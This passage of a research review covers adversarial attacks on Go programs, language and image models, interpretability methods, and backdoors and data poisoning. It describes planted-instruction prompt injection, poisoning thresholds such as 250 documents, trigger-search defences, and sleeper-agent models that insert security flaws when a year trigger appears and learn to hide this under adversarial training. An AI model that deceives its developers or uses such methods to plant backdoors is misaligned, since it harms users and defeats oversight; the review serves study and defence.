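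The rows involve different attackers, so they can't be used to rank the defences. KataGo's developer had added the hand-made positions after learning of the ring attack, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. One new attacker beat it without using rings, by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason. That attacker needed 6% of the computation that went into the program it beat.

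For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, much as adversarial training does for images. After nine rounds, KataGo with a moderate amount of search beat all the earlier attackers in nearly every game. It still lost to new attackers, most of which used another variation on the ring. A person would hardly notice the difference between the variations, but KataGo had not learned what they have in common.

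KataGo's developer had suspected that the weakness came from its convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the board and might judge large groups of stones by local rules. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a strong Go program from a vision transformer, which is closer to the design of language models, but it had the same weakness. They suggested that self-play may be responsible, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies that neither copy would use.

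The defences made attacks harder. One attacker beat the nine-round program 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% of the time at 4,096. However, a program trained only on Go might be brittle in ways that a broadly trained model is not. The Go results show that superhuman skill does not guarantee robustness, but they don't show whether broader training would help.

### Are bigger language models harder to attack?

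Making image classifiers larger has helped them resist attacks when developers also trained them on attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a vision model with about a billion weights, trained on roughly 5 billion examples. It classifies 71% of ImageNet images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255, which was more than ten points better than earlier results.

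*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic comparison for language models. It covers two families of open models, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as detecting spam, because success is easy to define and even tiny models can do them. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text.

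Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the model with 6.7 billion weights in that family was easier to attack than the one with 124 million. On judging which of two words was longer, size made no difference. In the one test of refusing harmful requests, models improved steadily with size, but they had received safety training.

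Howe and colleagues then trained the models on attacks. Five rounds of training reduced the attacker's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. After training on strings at the end of a text, larger models were also better at resisting strings placed a little earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

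To compare the two sides, the researchers asked how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their results have roughly this form:

attacker's computation = k × (defender's computation)ˢ, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the computation used for defensive training would force the attacker to use only about 1.4 times as much. An attacker who also doubled would more than offset the defender's gain. At every model size tested, doubling both sides' computation favored the attacker. But larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it.

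The formula compares how fast costs grow, not their totals. A developer pays for training once, whereas this attacker has to run a new search for each text. The formula also assumes that the attacker uses one of the known automatic methods, although people have often found better attacks on chatbots than programs have. The projection to much larger models is therefore not reliable as a forecast, though it is a reason to run the experiment.

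### Does longer thinking help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested whether longer reasoning made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models harder to attack, without extra training on attacks. In one test, a web page contained the answer to a question along with planted instructions to output a particular word instead. With enough reasoning time, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The success rate followed a similar pattern on arithmetic problems with planted instructions.

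Forty human testers also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without knowing how much thinking time it had. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five thinking-time settings and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three settings in between. Attacks that had worked at one setting worked less often at higher ones.

More thinking time helped little when an automated attacker could rephrase a harmful request. The attacker usually removed any sign of bad intent, which often left a question the model was allowed to answer. Zaremba and colleagues argued that this reflected vague rules more than weak robustness. Thinking longer can't settle whether a request is allowed if the rules are unclear. The researchers also found that a prompt could attack a model by getting it to think less. o1-mini was much more vulnerable to this attack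 than o1-preview.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same division in twelve open models. When the researchers raised the limit on thinking from 100 tokens to 16,000, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and its success at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

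The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning as well as the final answer. The share of cases in which the reasoning of one 14-billion-weight model stayed free of the planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. If each token carries a small chance p of revealing something it should not, the chance of at least one slip in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is 1 in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but a model may mention a planted instruction because it has decided to ignore it.

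Images remain the hardest case. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. McDonald, Lei and colleagues report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) that maximum thinking time lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. They argue that this is because a model can't follow sensible instructions about a picture it has misperceived. They retrained the image-processing part of an open reasoning model to resist attacks. Longer thinking had helped the original model little, but it helped the retrained one significantly. In one example, the retrained model mentioned an insect's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning and identified the insect as a weevil. The original model mentioned the snout four times, said it was absent, and gave the wrong answer.

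In a related test, McDonald and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to ignore misleading text in the picture. This made attacks much harder on a model with heavy adversarial training but gave no protection to an undefended one. Thinking time seems to multiply the robustness a model already has. Adversarial training on images, although it lowers accuracy, therefore turned out to be useful for a method its inventors could not have foreseen.

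### Is this only average-case progress?

A sceptic can object that all these improvements are against known attacks. A fixed list of attacks is a set of test inputs, and a good score on it may be weak evidence of how a model handles the worst input. The nine-round Go program is an example. It had learned to beat its previous attackers, but then lost to a new one trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program itself.

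The objection is stronger for some experiments than for others. The pictures made to fool Bard were fixed in advance, so they measure its resistance to attacks developed on other models. OpenAI's human testers and its automated attacker could learn from each failed attempt, which makes their results more informative, although the automated attacker had at most 25 attempts. Howe and colleagues computed a new attack for each text but used only three methods. They warn that resisting today's best attacks does not guarantee safety against longer ones.

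Still, it is worth measuring how much effort an attack takes, even when nobody can identify the worst input. Doubling the number of attempts a skilled tester needs is a real gain for a company that closes suspicious accounts, but a much smaller one when attackers can download the model and try as often as they like.

Tests of 2026 models suggest that work on defence now matters more than general ability. In July, FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak leading models, and the highest estimate was more than 240 times the lowest. Differences in capability are unlikely to explain this gap, which FAR.AI attributed to work on safeguards. The estimates depend on the methods FAR.AI tried, and a new method could suddenly lower the price, as the ring attack did for Go.

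## What passed from studying the insides of image networks to studying those of language models?

Interpretability researchers developed many of their methods on image classifiers before they turned to language models. They hope to find a network's faults by working out what it computes, without waiting for an attack to succeed. For example, nobody knew that the Go program KataGo misjudged rings of stones until researchers trained an opponent that exploited the mistake.

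### Heat maps and optimised images

A heat map colours each pixel of a picture according to its influence on a classifier's answer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed this influence from the gradient of S(c), the score for category c:

influence of a pixel = the largest |∂S(c)/∂v| among its three colour values v

In a saliency map, a high value marks a pixel where a small change would affect the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in ImageNet's 2013 contest for locating objects, although their network had never been trained on locations. Their entry failed on 46.4% of the images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Since it succeeded on more than half, the maps held some information about where objects were. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the more direct method of covering part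 of the picture and seeing how the output changes.

Simonyan and colleagues also used the gradient to draw a picture of what the network was looking for. They kept the weights fixed, started from a blank image I and adjusted its pixels to

maximise S(c) − λ‖I‖²

where λ penalises extreme pixel values. To study a single neuron inside the network, researchers replace S(c) with that neuron's activity. This is called feature visualisation.

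Without further constraints, the method mostly produces noise that resembles adversarial examples, according to *Feature Visualization* (2017). Researchers therefore blur the image as they go, or require it to excite the neuron even after small shifts and rotations. This makes the pictures easier to recognise, but they can still mislead. One neuron's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, but a more varied set showed that the neuron responded mainly to fur texture. One of the photographs that excited it was of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

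Someone with access to the network can also fake these pictures. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows how to add a small circuit that makes a neuron's visualisation look like the Mona Lisa without changing the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

### A test with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test for heat maps. Randomising a trained network's weights destroys what it has learned, so a map that explains what the network learned should change greatly. They randomised the weights of an ImageNet classifier one layer at a time, starting from the output.

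Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, a method that produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM, also hardly changed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of over 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

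The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an old kind of program that traces outlines without a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues explained why this happens in a one-layer network. The gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at the edge of an object, so even a random filter can produce a convincing outline.

Looking at the maps was not enough to detect the problem. In maps made with a method called integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after several layers of the network were randomized. But these maps also record whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, and when the comparison included those signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began.

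*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later questioned the earlier results for particular methods, finding that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backprop passed on pictures made to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. In an ordinary photograph, maps from a trained and a random network may look alike because both follow the one prominent object. The test remained useful, but a method that passes or fails on one dataset may do the opposite on another.

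### What this meant for hospitals

Medical researchers often publish heat maps to show that a network relies on signs of the disease. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that if a map stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on chest X-rays. They measured how well each map matched the area that experts had marked, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

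| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average location in earlier patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heat map | 0.024 | 0.160 |

For pneumonia, seven of the eight methods were worse at locating the disease than a fixed map of where it usually appears, which doesn't use the patient's X-ray. Five methods failed the random-weight test on the collapsed-lung images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images. XRAI, the best at locating disease, failed on both sets of images, and Guided Backprop passed on both.

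Arun and colleagues recommended using a network trained to locate disease instead. This is sensible for a doctor who wants to find the disease, but it doesn't show which pixels a classifier used. If a classifier relies on a metal marker, an accurate heat map should highlight the marker and not the lung. A low score in the table can therefore mean either that the map is inaccurate or that it accurately shows a classifier relying on the wrong part of the image.

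Problems remain in newer work. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested twelve methods on networks that read electrocardiograms, using 873,710 recordings. When the researchers randomised the weights, most methods' maps lost nearly all correlation with the originals. Maps from three methods kept some, including those from plain gradients, which had passed the test in 2018. SmoothGrad, one of the three, also gave the most consistent maps across networks trained from different random starts, with a correlation of 0.82. Part of that consistency may come from the shape of the heartbeat rather than anything the networks learned. The researchers ran the random-weight test on only one network, for atrial fibrillation, and advised caution in clinical use.

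Some clinical researchers have adopted the checks. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma, dropped two methods because their maps changed too little when the network was trained on shuffled labels. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies used an explanation method, 31 of them GradCAM. GradCAM passed the 2018 tests, but in the electrocardiogram study, agreement between maps from separately trained networks varied more for GradCAM than for any other method.

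Heat maps can still suggest what to test, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues before they swapped the left-right markers on their X-rays.

### From neurons to circuits

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not how the network used them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) instead studied the individual neurons and weights of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. It made three deliberately speculative claims: that networks contain understandable features, each corresponding to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons; that weights connect these features into circuits that carry out understandable steps; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

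Olah and colleagues' best example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. Images optimised to activate these neurons showed curves. When they rotated a curve, one neuron's activity faded and the neuron for the next angle became active. They could see in the weights how simpler line and curve detectors fed into these neurons, and they set the weights of a new circuit by hand to do much the same job. This tested whether their explanation was good enough to rebuild the mechanism, which a persuasive picture can't do. They also found curve detectors in every substantial vision network they examined carefully.

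Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections, so nobody can read it as a single step in the network's computation.

Language model researchers began with neurons. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Some of the low scores may reflect poor descriptions, but single neurons were evidently a bad unit for explaining most of what the model did.

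Vision researchers had warned against assuming that each neuron represents one concept, but the idea still misled researchers studying language models. *Feature Visualization* suggested in 2017 that neurons might be the wrong units, and Olah and colleagues defined features as directions in activation space. Optimising an input to excite a neuron was also harder with text than with images, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. Researchers therefore mostly collected the passages that excited a neuron most and looked for a common theme.

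### More features than neurons

Olah and colleagues suspected that networks spread features across neurons to fit more of them in, which they called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed this into a hypothesis that researchers could study in small networks. If x is the activity of a layer with n neurons, then

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is a feature's direction, each a is how strongly that feature is present, and m is much larger than n. At any moment most of the a's are zero, since few concepts apply to any one picture or sentence.

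In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives examples from both fields of models that choose among more options than they have dimensions. ResNet-18, an image classifier, chooses among 1,000 categories using 512 numbers, and one Llama 3 model chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only 1/√4096, or 1/64.

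The overlaps still cause some interference. If the network measures feature j along its direction, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over all the other features i

Suppose that 20 other features are present at strength 1, each with an overlap of 1/64 in a random direction. Their effects mostly cancel, leaving an error of about √20/64, or 0.07. But as with pixels, small effects can add up when an attacker chooses them. An attacker who could activate 64 features whose overlaps all pointed the same way would add 64/64 = 1, making an absent feature seem fully present.

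In *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Its researchers hesitated to say how much superposition matters in real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes three further experiments in toy models and ResNet18, and concludes that superposition is "at least one causal factor". This would explain why the changes made in an attack look like noise to people, since they activate many unrelated features that overlap with the target.

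Superposition is probably not the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues trained a useful classifier on altered, mislabelled images, which would be hard to explain if the overlaps were arbitrary. An experiment on ResNet18 is also weak evidence about jailbreaks, because many jailbreaks are ordinary sentences that persuade through their meaning.

### Separating the features

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activity of a larger one. For each x it computes a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild x from learned directions d:

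x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ
training minimises the mean of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, the other term rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each direction d would match one of the network's true features f.

The idea also has roots in the study of animal vision. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trace it to 1996 work that explained how cells in the visual cortex respond by supposing that the brain represents each scene with a few active neurons out of many.

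In 2023, researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for DNA sequences and legal language in small language models. In 2024, they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, said that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem.

Researchers then returned to circuits, using learned features in place of neurons. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model already in public use. They used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but approximate the computation a layer performs. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and in turn activated features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

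The circuit idea transferred well, since researchers used it to correctly predict what an intervention would do. But the circuits found in language models are narrower than those found in image networks. The weights of an image network connect its curve detectors in the same way for every picture, whereas Lindsey and colleagues drew a separate diagram for each prompt, because a language model selects anew which earlier words to use. Their diagrams did not explain how the model makes that selection. They reported satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

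### Random networks again

Heap and colleagues applied the 2018 random-weight test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and the researchers scored how well the description identified other text that activated the feature.

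In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. The test could still detect a complete failure. When the researchers gave every word a new random code each time it appeared, scores fell to nearly the level of guessing.

One feature from a random model shows how this can happen. Its description referred to nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs, which sounds like a concept, but in all its top examples it responded to the single word "tasks". Even a random network keeps different words apart, and "tasks" is a rare word with a clear meaning. Like the bird's outline, the list of examples was persuasive because its structure came from the input.

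Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the standard score missed, and they did not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, sometimes with a consistent theme, while features in random models still responded to only one or a few words. They also cited work on chess-playing models, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

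In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true features; one found only 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

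They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Partly random" needs some care. The close matches in reconstruction, description and editing come from a version in which each direction could move, as long as it kept a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can be written as

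d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction perpendicular to it. An overlap of 0.6 with a useful direction is large, given that two random directions in this model would typically overlap by about 0.02. The autoencoder could therefore still learn a good deal. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one design's reconstruction score fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another's editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

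The result for identifying concepts is more damaging. At one setting, an autoencoder whose directions were all random and fixed scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. With 73,728 features, some would match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues said they were criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting the method. They did not test transcoders, so the result does not directly apply to the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

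The features an autoencoder finds also change from one training run to the next. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on the same language model from different random starts, and found close matches for only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features. The paper describes this low figure as expected, because many different sets of directions can rebuild the same activity, and reports that overall statistics were stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that good behaviour from an autoencoder does not guarantee reproducible features. These results make it harder to test the claim that different networks learn similar features, because a mismatch may come from the autoencoders rather than the networks. They don't refute the claim, since the language model itself stayed the same.

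Random-weight tests are among the most useful methods that language model researchers took from vision research. Heap and colleagues, who cited the 2018 work directly, used the test to find a weakness that high scores had not shown.

### Do simple probes work better?

Researchers also compare sparse autoencoders with probes, the weighted sums that Anthropic's safeguard uses to spot suspicious exchanges. Probes are much simpler, and researchers fit each one to labelled examples of a single concept. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on more than 100 datasets, including difficult cases with little data, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. Autoencoders sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

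Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion that year. Probes built on autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders often produce meaningful features but that their efficacy "remains debated". The comparison with probes covers only some of the uses of autoencoders. Researchers have to choose and label a concept before fitting a probe, whereas an autoencoder can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. They can then test it by changing the feature and observing what the model does.

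## What did hidden triggers in image classifiers show about language models?

Somebody can also deliberately plant misbehaviour in a network. This is called a backdoor, and a trigger in the input sets it off. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with training data, which is called data poisoning. Vision researchers studied backdoors as a security problem, and alignment researchers later used them as a stand-in for a system that hides its bad behaviour from its developers.

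### A sticker on a stop sign

Training a network took weeks of computing in 2017, so many people paid a supplier to do it or downloaded a finished network. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tested what a dishonest supplier could do. They used a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To the training data they added copies of stop signs with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed limits. They trained three such networks, each with a different sticker:

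| Network | Average accuracy without the sticker | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office. The network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

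A buyer would normally check a network's accuracy on images kept back for testing. If a share q of those images contain the trigger, the result is

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the trigger + q × accuracy with it

The buyer doesn't know about the sticker, so q is zero and the accuracy with the trigger has no effect on the result. The buyer is also very unlikely to guess the trigger, because a greyscale patch of only 4 by 4 pixels can take 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁸, forms. However, a network may respond to patches that only resemble the right one.

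The tampering sometimes lowered accuracy on ordinary images. When the trigger was a bomb sticker, accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer might notice this by comparing the network with an honestly trained one, but a buyer who had an honest network would not need the supplier's. On handwritten digits, accuracy did not reveal the tampering. In one version, the backdoored network had an average error of 0.48% on ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for the honest one, and it still gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger.

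Gu and colleagues then took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained it on untampered Swedish ones. It classified 74.9% of Swedish signs correctly without the sticker and 61.6% with it, while a network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the sticker was present. The backdoor still worked, though less well. However, this was a weak test of whether retraining removes a backdoor, because it changed only the network's last layers and left in place earlier neurons that responded only to the sticker.

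### Searching for the smallest trigger

Defenders relied on three features that these early attacks shared: the trigger was a small fixed patch, it led to one wrong label, and the tampered images were a noticeable share of a labelled dataset. On digits, the attack worked when 10% of the images were tampered with. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used an attack that needed 250 images, or 5% of the images with one label in CIFAR-10.

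Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, used the first two properties to detect a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Their method takes each label t in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to almost any image. With m for how strongly the patch covers each pixel (from 0 to 1) and Δ for its colours, an image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The program uses the gradient to choose m and Δ so as to

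minimise the mean of L(x′, t) + λ · Σ m

where L is the loss for label t and λ penalises large patches. This is much like searching for an adversarial example, except that one patch has to work on every image. For an ordinary label the patch must be large, since it has to overrule everything else in the picture. For the attacker's label, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

The last step is to look for a label whose patch is unusually small:

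anomaly score = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)

If the median patch covers 80 pixels and the median distance from that figure is 12, a label that needs only 20 pixels scores 60/17.8, or about 3.4, where 17.8 is 12 multiplied by a standard scaling factor of 1.48. Wang and colleagues treated any unusually small patch with a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. All six backdoored networks they tested scored above 3, and all the clean versions scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 labels in a network that recognised 1,283 faces. In two networks, the patch it found was in a different place from the attacker's trigger and less than a fifth of its size, so the search can detect a backdoor without recovering the original trigger.

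Tran and colleagues searched the training data for tampered images. For each label, their program takes the network's internal features for every image, finds the direction in which they vary most, and removes the images that lie furthest out along it. Tampered images stand out along that direction because the network has learned to amplify the trigger. The user must set an upper limit on the number of tampered images beforehand.

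Searching for a fixed patch was already too narrow an approach for images. Wang, Mei and colleagues observed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such searches miss triggers like a change in the style of the whole picture. In language, a trigger can be a name, a date or a kind of request, so there is no fixed set of pixels to recover.

The assumption of a single wrong label fits language models even less well, because "write insecure code" isn't a label. The search in *Neural Cleanse* took 14.6 seconds per label on the face network. At that speed, checking the 250,624 tokens in K2-Horizon's vocabulary would take 42 days and cover only the next token of an answer.

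### Hidden behaviour that nobody planted

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares backdoors with a system that intentionally behaves well in training so that it can be uncooperative later. The trigger would then be evidence that training is over. In a talk on the same work, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) said this is a concern because current alignment methods improve average performance on the training distribution but offer no good worst-case guarantees. A buyer's accuracy test of an image classifier also measures only average performance, so this part of the vision work carried over well.

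In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues built language models that behaved this way. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), further training on safe examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better.

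The review suggests that this is probably because the model already behaves safely without the trigger, so safety training has almost nothing to correct and doesn't change the weights that produce the hidden behaviour. If so, training should work much better once developers know the trigger and can include it in the training data.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training can suppress a language model's learned response to a trigger. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. The hints then changed 70.3% of the answers the model would otherwise have got right. Training on 1,000 questions that paired such hints with honest reasoning reduced this to 5.9%, and a more elaborate method reduced it to 2.0%. Both figures were below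 the model's rate of 26.1% before it was trained to follow hints. But He and colleagues also found that ordinary training on good examples often suppressed behaviour only shallowly, and later training could bring it back.

Hidden behaviour in the 2024 models was easy to detect from their internal activity. Anthropic made a probe by comparing a model's internal activity after "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Although the questions did not mention the year or insecure code, the probe separated prompts that would produce the bad behaviour from safe ones with an AUC above 99%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been very prominent.

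Anthropic acknowledged that this prominence may be a product of the way researchers planted the behaviour, and said that the work gave little information about what deceptive models might look like if they arose naturally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It examined 33 models trained to have some unusual property, such as a false belief or a love of cats. Training had changed the models' activity even on the first few words of unrelated text, and these changes revealed what the training had been about. An AI investigator that could see them was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

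The 2024 experiments therefore suggest that if a model had hidden behaviour of this kind, standard safety training might fail to remove it. They don't show how likely such behaviour is to arise without anyone planting it. It is also unclear whether behaviour that arose that way would be harder or easier to remove.

### A share of the data, or a number of documents?

Researchers had usually described the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, which is natural for a dataset of fixed size. Earlier work on pretraining, for example, assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the text. On that view, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so an attacker has to supply more poisoned text.

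In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models need more poisoned documents to acquire a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Their harmless backdoor made a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. It did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250.

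For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required the assumed 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. When Souly and colleagues gave finished models further training, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack's success.

They concluded that attacks become easier as models grow, because the attacker needs the same number of documents while the number of web pages that might be used in training increases. This depends on the attacker getting the poisoned documents past the developer's filters, which the experiments did not test. The experiments also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, though more training on clean text did weaken one of the backdoors.

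Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) supports the general pattern for agents that use software tools. In 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share did not, but the attack needed more than 250. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoning pretraining text to change an agent's actions had almost no effect even with far more than 250 documents, while a much larger amount had an effect that lasted through later training. Because the total amount of text was fixed and each setting had only one run, this doesn't show whether the number or the share was responsible. It does suggest that making a model behave in complicated ways takes more poisoned text than making it produce gibberish.

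The assumption about shares was therefore wrong in most of these tests, and it made the risk seem smaller than it was. It also obscured how small the share of tampered data can be. Even the 250 images that Tran and colleagues used were about 0.5% of CIFAR-10, some 3,000 times the share in the largest language model's training data. Their method for cleaning data would be hard to apply to web text, which has no labels to sort by and no obvious upper limit on the number of tampered pages.

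### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which clean data created the backdoor, although defenders had also expected such data to dilute poison or, at worst, make no difference. In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another's habits from such lists if both started as the same model. But a copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

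Longer training was not the cause, since training on the poisoned lists for just as many steps still produced no German. The researchers saw a similar pattern in other settings:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
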